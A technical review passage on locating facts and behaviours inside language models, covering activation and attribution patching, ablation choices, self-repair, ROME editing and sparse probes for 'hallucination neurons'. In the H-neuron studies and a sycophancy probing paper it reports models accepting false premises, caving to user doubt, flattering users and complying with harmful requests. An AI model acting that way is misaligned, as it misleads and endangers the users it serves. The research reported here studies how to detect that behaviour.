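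In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so the information there seems to have needed the later MLP blocks to influence the answer. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

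The size of the peak depends partly on how many MLP blocks are restored at once. Causal tracing usually restores several neighbouring blocks together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this produces a sharper peak than restoring each block separately and adding up the effects. A wide window can therefore make the computation look localized even when no single layer in it has a large effect.

Searching from coarse to fine can also miss units. Suppose one neuron in a block raises the score for "Paris" by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Patching the whole block shows no effect, so the search never tests either neuron separately. Testing groups is reliable only if a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects and those effects don't cancel. Group size is also a compromise, because larger groups take more runs to split up and smaller groups leave more groups to test.

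### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs by using the gradient. Let $M$ be the output measure, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Let $s$ be a neuron's activation on the clean prompt and $s'$ its activation on the corrupted prompt. If we treat $M$ as a function of this one activation and hold everything before it fixed, the first-order approximation is

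$$M(s') \approx M(s) + (s' - s)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s}$$

so the estimated effect of patching the neuron is

$$\hat{I} = (s' - s)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s}$$

For example, if the activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. For a unit that is a vector, such as a head's output, the multiplication becomes a dot product.

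Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $s$ and $s'$ for every unit, and one backward pass from $M$ gives every gradient. These three passes replace the 9,175,040 runs in the example. Patching the units with the largest estimates then reveals false positives but not false negatives. Integrated gradients and RelP, which appear in later circuit studies, calculate the gradient differently.

### Two ways the estimate goes wrong

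Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives. The first is saturated attention. The softmax that produces attention weights is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is close to zero, even if the patch would change the weight substantially.

Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens, and the preferred token's query-key score is 8 higher than the other's. Its attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or about 0.9997. If the corrupted prompt changes this lead from 8 to −2, the weight falls to about 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient of the weight with respect to the lead is about 0.00034 at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts a change of about −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

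Kramár and colleagues' solution is to recompute the softmax and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query at position $t$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I} = \sum_{u \le t} \big(A^{\text{patched}}(t,u) - A(t,u)\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A(t,u)}$$

where $A(t,u)$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $u$. Keys need a similar sum over all the queries that use them. Doing this for every query and key costs less than two extra forward passes.

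The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. A neuron can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose its direct effect is +1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of +0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, making it −1.0, the estimated total is 0 and the neuron drops out of the ranking.

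To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which recalculates the estimates once for each layer with the gradient through that layer's output blocked, then averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.0. In a 12-layer model where only that later layer responds to the neuron, the average with their scaling is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is less than half the true effect, but it is no longer zero. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer.

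AtP\* combines attribution patching, the softmax correction and GradDrop. Estimating every neuron's effect with it in Llama 3.1 8B and then patching the top 1,024 neurons would take about 1,060 passes.

### How well the estimates rank units

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For a few pairs of prompts, they patched the units individually to find the true ranking, then counted how many passes each method needed to find and confirm the top units. One pair was about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and another was about who received a drink in a bar. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching units in random order, and fewer than methods that patch blocks or random subsets.

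In Pythia-12B, the softmax correction removed most of the false negatives among queries and keys. GradDrop helped most with a few neurons that had large true effects but very low estimates. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

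On the one pair of random texts the researchers tried, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective. When they averaged over many pairs, GradDrop helped less, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They therefore recommend AtP\* for single pairs, but plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many pairs.

These tests check the ranking of the units but don't establish how closely an estimated effect matches the real one. They cover only one family of models. Kramár and colleagues expect the method to be less accurate for large parts such as whole layers, where a patch changes more at once and the response is less linear.

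They also propose checking for missed units by patching many random subsets of units instead of patching each unit separately. For each unit, the check compares the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. If effects are additive, the difference is roughly the unit's own effect, and a statistical test puts an upper limit on the largest effect outside the top 1,024. Like the coarse-to-fine search, this limit depends on additivity, so the check could still miss two units that can replace each other.

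### What to put in a unit's place

Patching needs a second prompt, but zero and mean ablation replace the unit's activation with a fixed value. Resampled ablation uses the activation from another input, which may be unrelated. All three ablations remove what the unit contributed on the original input, but they can also give later layers a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, which can itself worsen the model's output.

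In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They replaced a random half of the coordinates inside attention heads, just before the output matrix, and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. One method they tested, peak ablation, replaces each activation with its most common value.

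| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 55.05% | 60.05% |
| Most common value | 44.54% | 51.30% |
| Average | 42.39% | 49.71% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% |
| Activation on random characters | 25.97% | 27.01% |
| Activation on random tokens | 27.51% | 26.10% |
| Activation on generated text | 29.90% | 17.93% |

Accuracy in Mistral 7B fell by about 9 points with one replacement and by 42 with another, although the units were chosen by the same random procedure. The three constant values gave similar results, and in OPT 1.3B their results differed by no more than the variation across random selections. Most of these units have values centred on zero, which would explain the similarity.

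Removing half of the units is far more drastic than removing one, so a scan of single units should show smaller differences. The resampled inputs were also unrelated to the text, unlike the matched prompts in activation patching. Even so, a drop in accuracy after ablation is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing it with the drop from ablating random units in the same way, as Cavus and colleagues did for their nine trivia neurons, helps separate the effect of losing a particular unit from general damage.

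How researchers corrupt a prompt can also change which parts of the model look important. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, once with random noise added to the subject and once with a different subject substituted. The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise, and it barely stood out with substitution. They did not conclude that the noise result was false. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, substitution gave the sharper peak.

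Zhang and Nanda also searched GPT-2 small for heads that help complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified a circuit for this task. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, replacing the repeated name with the other one identified one of the three heads that copy the name to the output, and adding noise identified none. Noise also made a head in the first layer appear harmful, though the earlier work had found it helpful. They found that noise had mostly destroyed this head's usual attention pattern, which supports their recommendation to use realistic replacement prompts. Because both methods found so few heads, the results also suggest that patching one head at a time misses much of this circuit with either method.

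### When later parts make up for an ablated one

A unit can also look unimportant because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. For 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the replacement's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer with its total effect after all later layers had responded.

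The total effect of removing a layer was often much smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model showed this backup behavior even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and had been proposed as one cause.

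Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several model families including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's score.

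Part of this repair comes from the normalisation just before the final scores. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, dividing by its typical size makes everything else larger. With $S$ and $S'$ as the typical size before and after the ablation of a head in the last layer, the change in the correct token's score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

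Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or neuron compensates for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda suggest, as a rough guide, that normalisation may account for around 30% of the repair. This share depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its greatest direct effect, the residual stream shrank on 90.66% with resampled ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They therefore advise against zero ablation, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed as an alternative.

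Neurons in later MLP blocks also contribute to the repair. Some normally counteract a head's output, and do so less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, but the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

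Rushing and Nanda speculate that models behave this way because many layers may each reduce the error still left in the prediction. If one head does not do a task, a later head could then detect that it remains undone. However, heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated patterns do not seem to be repaired, which counts against this explanation.

The main problem with an exhaustive scan is redundancy. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, ablating each one separately shows no effect, so a scan of single units misses both. Testing pairs would reveal them, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, even without counting token positions. Testing pairs of attention heads is more practical because there are only 523,776.

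How serious this is depends on the purpose of the scan. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit only requires separating important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts usually have much larger effects than the rest, so a head may still stand out when the model partly repairs its loss. This argument is weaker for heads near the cutoff and fails where repair is complete.

### Layers that reverse the one before

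Compensation after an ablation is easier to understand if later layers also adjust earlier layers' contributions during normal use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for this adjustment in seven families of open models. For each pair of layers, they averaged the cosine between the two layers' outputs over about 100,000 tokens. A cosine of 1 means the outputs point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

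In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of around −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not show this pattern, and neither did GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training but had begun to appear by 21%, so the model seems to learn it.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by changing the strength of the previous layer's contribution to its input. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and the response was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output in some cases pointed in the same direction as the removed contribution, mostly in early layers. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that it may be a separate mechanism.

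The next layer reverses the previous layer's output only in some directions. The researchers approximated the next layer's response as linear and examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The next layer removed almost everything the previous layer had added in one group of these directions and increased it by about half in another.

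The study did not run ablation scans, so its relevance to them is indirect. A neuron may look very active but have little effect on the final output if the next layer removes its contribution. Patching a neuron also changes both its own contribution and the next layer's correction, and attribution patching can suffer from cancellation in cases like this. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so experience with patching GPT-2 may not carry over fully to newer models.

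### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. They treated an MLP block's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$, the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name, to a value that carries facts about the subject. To store a new value $v$, their method, ROME, changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

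where $C$ summarises the keys from ordinary text and helps to limit changes to other facts. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. On one standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to support the claim that tracing had found the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that claim on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and edited the fact at those layers in separate trials. They judged each edit mainly by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

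Tracing results barely helped predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variance in success across all edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the layer look more important than it is, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, which leaves little for tracing to predict at the other layers. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it added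 at most 3.2 points.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override information that the model carries in others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact during a normal run and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Tracing did help with broader choices. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens.

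For the layer-based editing methods that Hase and colleagues tested, trying the edit at several layers was a far better way to choose a layer than tracing the fact. Their experiments used short English prompts about simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared whole layers, so they don't show whether tracing a single neuron would be a better guide to editing it.

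## Probes that pick out a few neurons

Patching every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes millions of runs, but a single ordinary run gives the activations of all of them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from ordinary runs to predict a property of the text, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations carry information about that property. To find out which neurons carry it, researchers restrict the probe to a few neurons.

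### How a probe chooses its neurons

Let $x_i$ be the list of neuron activations for example $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which has one weight $w_j$ for each neuron and predicts the probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise the prediction loss

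$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, while the researcher may have only a few thousand labelled examples. Many different sets of probe weights then fit the examples perfectly, so the researcher needs another rule to choose between them.

One such rule allows at most $k$ non-zero weights. Finding the best $k$ neurons is hard because a layer with 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs and over two quadrillion sets of five. Most researchers therefore score each neuron separately, keep the top $k$ and fit the probe again on those. This is fast, but it tends to pick several neurons that carry the same information, and it misses neurons useful only in combination. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) filtered the neurons by such a score and then, for small $k$,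 used an exact method to find the best set among those left. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

The alternative is to charge the probe for using weights at all. The L1 and L2 penalties give the objectives

$$\text{L1:}\quad \min_w\; \mathcal{L}(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad \min_w\; \mathcal{L}(w) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

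An L1 penalty grows by $\lambda$ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, however small the move. The weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the loss faster than that, so the probe is sparse. An L2 penalty is close to zero for very small weights, so almost every neuron gets some weight and the probe is dense.

The two penalties treat duplicates differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations on every example, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2 on them. The predictions depend only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so the penalty alone decides how to split it:

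| Weights | L1 penalty (÷ λ) | L2 penalty (÷ λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for any split of the weight between the two neurons in which neither weight is negative, including one that drops a neuron completely. The L2 penalty is lowest only when the weight is divided equally.

Many neurons are strongly correlated. When two are, an L1 penalty tends to put most of the weight on the one that predicts slightly better in the sample, and a new sample can reverse the choice. L1 also favours neurons with larger activations, because a neuron whose activation is always half of another's needs twice the weight to have the same effect and so incurs twice the penalty. A neuron that an L1 probe leaves out may therefore carry as much information as one it keeps.

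### Knowledge neurons and early sparse probes

Some earlier work linked single neurons to single facts without a probe. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues gave BERT, an older Google model, factual sentences with a word missing and used attribution scores to find the neurons that most supported the correct word. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) describe the result in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, writing that suppressing these "knowledge neurons" prevents the model from expressing the fact.

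Niu and colleagues (2024) objected to the term "knowledge neuron" in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They found that the same editing methods could change how a model expressed certain grammatical patterns, which few people would call facts. They argued that the MLP weights store complex patterns in language, which don't amount to knowledge. On this view, if a model stops producing the right word when a neuron is suppressed, that shows the neuron helps produce the word, but not that it stores the fact.

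Gurnee and colleagues probed the neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text, including its language, parts of speech and the occupations of people it mentions. They varied $k$ to see how many neurons each property needed. A probe with $k = 1$ picks out a single neuron.

In the early layers, many properties, such as the compound "social security", needed a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases, as one would expect from superposition. In the middle layers, some broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, although the trend differed between properties.

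Gurnee and colleagues caution that the meaning of a successful probe depends on the examples it has to tell apart. A probe for politicians may find a neuron for politics in general if it only has to tell politicians' names from other people's names, or a neuron for people if it has to tell them from random words. They also say that the available methods can't prove that a neuron responds to only one thing.

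### The search for hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most prominent recent claim based on a sparse probe. In *H-Neurons*, they reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating, or giving a plausible but false answer.

Their questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia. Like Cavus and colleagues after them, they sampled ten answers to each and kept only the questions with consistent results: 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 to which it always gave a false answer, leaving out those where it declined to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that stated the answer. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the output of the whole MLP block. In the notation used earlier, with activation $s_j$, output vector $v_j$ and block output $m$, this measure is

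$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{|s_j|\,\|v_j\|}{\|m\|}$$

CETT ignores the sign of the activation, so it doesn't distinguish the two opposite effects that a gated neuron can have on the stream.

The probe was trained to separate the answer tokens of false responses from all other tokens, including the answer tokens of true responses and the remaining tokens of both. This makes it less likely to select neurons that respond to any factual claim or to any text at all. Gao and colleagues fitted the probe with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. Based on the proportions they report, there were roughly 9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

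On new TriviaQA questions, the probes were right 70.1% to 83.6% of the time across six models, 14 to 20 percentage points more than probes given the same number of random neurons. The TriviaQA probes also beat random neurons on biomedical and web search questions in every model. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, they did better in five models but worse in Llama 3.1 8B, at 43.1% against 50.6%. Probes trained on the chat models still worked on their base models, so the signal seems to arise before training for conversation.

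To test whether the neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four generally became more frequent as the factor rose, although not steadily in every model. The researchers concluded that H-neurons encode a tendency to comply with the user, and that false answers are one result of it.

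These tests measured compliance, not the rate of false answers to ordinary questions. They compared different factors for the same neurons, with no matching experiment on random neurons. Gao and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the chosen neurons suppressed. They did this to avoid neurons that the model needs for other work, but it means they selected the set partly for being harmless to remove.

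### Testing whether the chosen neurons are special

Cavus and colleagues tested this claim in their search of Gemma 3 4B, described earlier. They also searched MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative. AUROC in the table is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on true and on false answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

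| Model | Questions | Neurons chosen, of 348,160 | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open (web search) | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ (biomedical) | 7 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open (web search) | 2 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

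The signal is therefore real, though it is weak on web search questions. Cavus and colleagues also say that their results exceed the original ones on trivia and biomedical questions, but the comparison isn't fair because the original figures are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons, while theirs are AUROC minus 0.5. They also attribute the original figures to a different family of models, but the numbers they quote match the row for Gemma 3 4B in Gao and colleagues' results.

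The labels also differ. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as an incorrect answer, so a question the model declined ten times goes into the same class as one it answered falsely ten times. Their probes may therefore be partly detecting refusals.

They then applied five diagnostics to test whether the probe had found particular neurons or only a usable sample from a larger group. For the trivia questions, they ran the diagnostics that don't involve intervention on a second run, which had selected ten neurons instead of nine.

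| Questions (Gemma 3 4B) | Chosen neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unchosen one | Overlap between resampled fits | Chosen neurons also at the top of an L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The correlation test found close substitutes for 19 of the 22 neurons, and L1 chooses arbitrarily among them. The paper gives no comparable figure for randomly chosen neurons, so such substitutes may be common throughout the model. Even if they are, the choice of H-neurons would be just as arbitrary.

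To measure stability, they drew five new training sets by sampling the original examples with replacement and fitted the probe to each. The overlap between two selections $S_1$ and $S_2$ is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

A value of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share between six and seven. Vaddi and Vaddi ran a similar check in 60 experiments on five other models, changing only the random seed, and got an average of 0.467. They took this as confirmation of a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat anything below 0.7 as a warning. Both conclusions are reasonable. Two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap, so the probe is responding to something stable, but a third or more of the list can change from one fit to the next.

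The comparison with L2 ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in a dense probe and took as many from the top as L1 had chosen. Only one of the ten trivia neurons appeared in both lists. Correlated neurons make this disagreement likely. Suppose 20 nearly identical neurons share a total weight of 2. L2 gives each about 0.1, so a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3 ranks above all of them, although the group carries more of the signal. L1 might put the whole weight of 2 on one of the 20. Neither ranking is the correct one, and this test largely detects the same problem as the correlation test.

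The remaining diagnostic that needs no intervention compares the neurons chosen for different questions. The trivia list shares four neurons with the biomedical list and one with the web search list, while the biomedical and web search lists share none. Cavus and colleagues calculate that the probability of sharing four by chance is about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. But this assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be chosen, and any search is probably more likely to choose neurons with large and variable contributions. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's biomedical list, so it is an obvious candidate for further tests.

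A probe can work on new questions even if a new search would choose other neurons. The trivia probe scored an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on web search questions. The biomedical probe scored only 0.626 on trivia, with a balanced accuracy of 0.502. It still tended to rank false answers slightly above true ones, but its cutoff separated the two about as well as chance.

Probes transfer much worse between tasks that differ more. Vaddi and Vaddi trained H-neuron probes on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding flaws in code. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it usually gave correct answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. Some probes may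 instead detect which answer the model is giving. If a model errs mostly by answering "yes" in one task and "no" in another, a neuron that is active when the model answers "yes" would predict errors in the first task and correct answers in the second.

### What suppressing the neurons did

The suppression test on the nine trivia neurons used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. Cavus and colleagues also doubled the neurons' activations and ran the same tests in MedGemma.

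| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Chosen neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons suppressed | 0.482 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, more than half as much. The difference is 1.0 point, or five answers in 500.

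Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the suppressed model with the unchanged one. The test compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right, and the result (p < 0.001) supports the claim that suppression affects accuracy. It doesn't establish the paper's claim of a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, because they report no test of the chosen neurons against the random ones and no measure of how much the random result varies.

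The reported p-value may overstate the evidence. In one run of 500 questions, a drop of 2.4 points means 12 fewer correct answers, which would be that significant only if almost every changed answer went from right to wrong. The test therefore probably pools the five seeds. If the seeds use the same questions, the pooled answers aren't independent.

Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, and doubling their activations lowered it slightly as well. The drop under suppression is also a problem for the idea that the neurons cause hallucinations, because suppressing them should then have raised accuracy or at least not reduced it. One explanation that would fit Gao and colleagues' theory is that the model became less compliant and declined more questions, since refusals count as incorrect. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from general damage, and Cavus and colleagues did not test whether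 the model's other abilities suffered.

The MedGemma results make an effect specific to the chosen neurons look even less likely. Suppressing those neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8. Since suppressing random neurons can change accuracy that much, a change of one or two points is weak evidence that any particular neurons matter.

Other attempts at control have also failed. Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers rose by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that steering the selected neurons did not reliably reduce false medical answers across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Both papers note that Gao and colleagues' positive results concern compliance. H-neurons could influence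 compliance and still have little effect on whether the model knows the answer.

### Comparing sparse probes with whole-layer probes

A researcher who only wants to detect false answers could skip the selection and train a probe on the whole residual vector at one layer. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared the two approaches at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. They scored every neuron by how far its average value differed between true and false answers, multiplied by the length of its output vector. They then gave a linear probe the top neurons from the whole model, as many as there are hidden dimensions. These are the AUROC values on questions about facts:

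| Input to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual vector after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The selected neurons did slightly better than the residual vector, but random neurons did better than both. The highest-scoring neurons came mostly from the upper layers, while a random set draws on every layer. The highest-scoring neurons also probably repeated much of the same information, because scoring each neuron separately doesn't account for overlap.

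The last layer is also a weak baseline, since the information isn't necessarily easiest to read there. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues instead used the residual vector from the best layer, and chose neurons only from that layer and earlier ones, the neurons and the residual vector performed nearly equally well. On TriviaQA, with a small neural network as the probe, the neurons were ahead by 0.002, 0.010 and 0.003 in the three models.

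Selection matters more when the probe can use only a few neurons. A linear probe on 16 selected neurons did better on TriviaQA than one on the last residual vector. The selected neurons also beat the average random set from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selection never helped in Qwen.

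Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar pattern in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B when they probed the neurons of one layer at a time. Probes using selected neurons did clearly better than those using random ones only below about 50 neurons, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe using 500 random neurons scored 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for one using the whole layer. The whole-layer probe may have done worse because, with over 14,000 inputs, it could more easily overfit its training examples.

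In Gao and colleagues' comparison, H-neurons easily beat equally small sets of random neurons, so they are efficient predictors. But this doesn't mean the information is confined to them, because a few hundred random neurons can recover most of it.

A probe on the whole residual vector locates information less specifically. It identifies a layer and token position where the information is available, and a direction in the stream, but not individual units. Rotating the stream's coordinates doesn't change the predictions of an L2-regularized probe, because the best weights rotate too and the sum of their squares stays the same.

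An L1 probe on hidden dimensions depends on the coordinates. In the earlier two-coordinate example, reading the plural feature takes weights of (1, 0) in the original model and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. The L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, although the models behave identically. If the feature were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the penalty would be almost 28. The penalty therefore favors signals that lie along a few hidden dimensions, and a short list of dimensions may reflect the penalty more than how the model works. This objection doesn't apply to neurons.

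How concentrated a probe's weights are can depend heavily on the units it reads. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma 2 models. When the probe read the residual stream, its weights all clustered near zero. When it read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a few features had large weights and the rest had almost none, which made the probe easier to interpret, but it was less accurate. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, changing the type of penalty made no noticeable difference to performance. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a concentrated or a spread-out answer is closer to the truth.

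A sparse probe can also select a neuron that has little to do with the property. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained probes to detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to approximate an MLP block's output from its input. Probes on neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988, which seems to suggest that the models have neurons for these phrases.

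Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked at the passage of ordinary web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This passage matched the target phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder feature and in almost none for the neuron. The neurons separated the phrase well from the other examples in the test, but other text activated them more strongly. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons to choose from, the chosen neuron matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

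## Small circuits of heads and neurons

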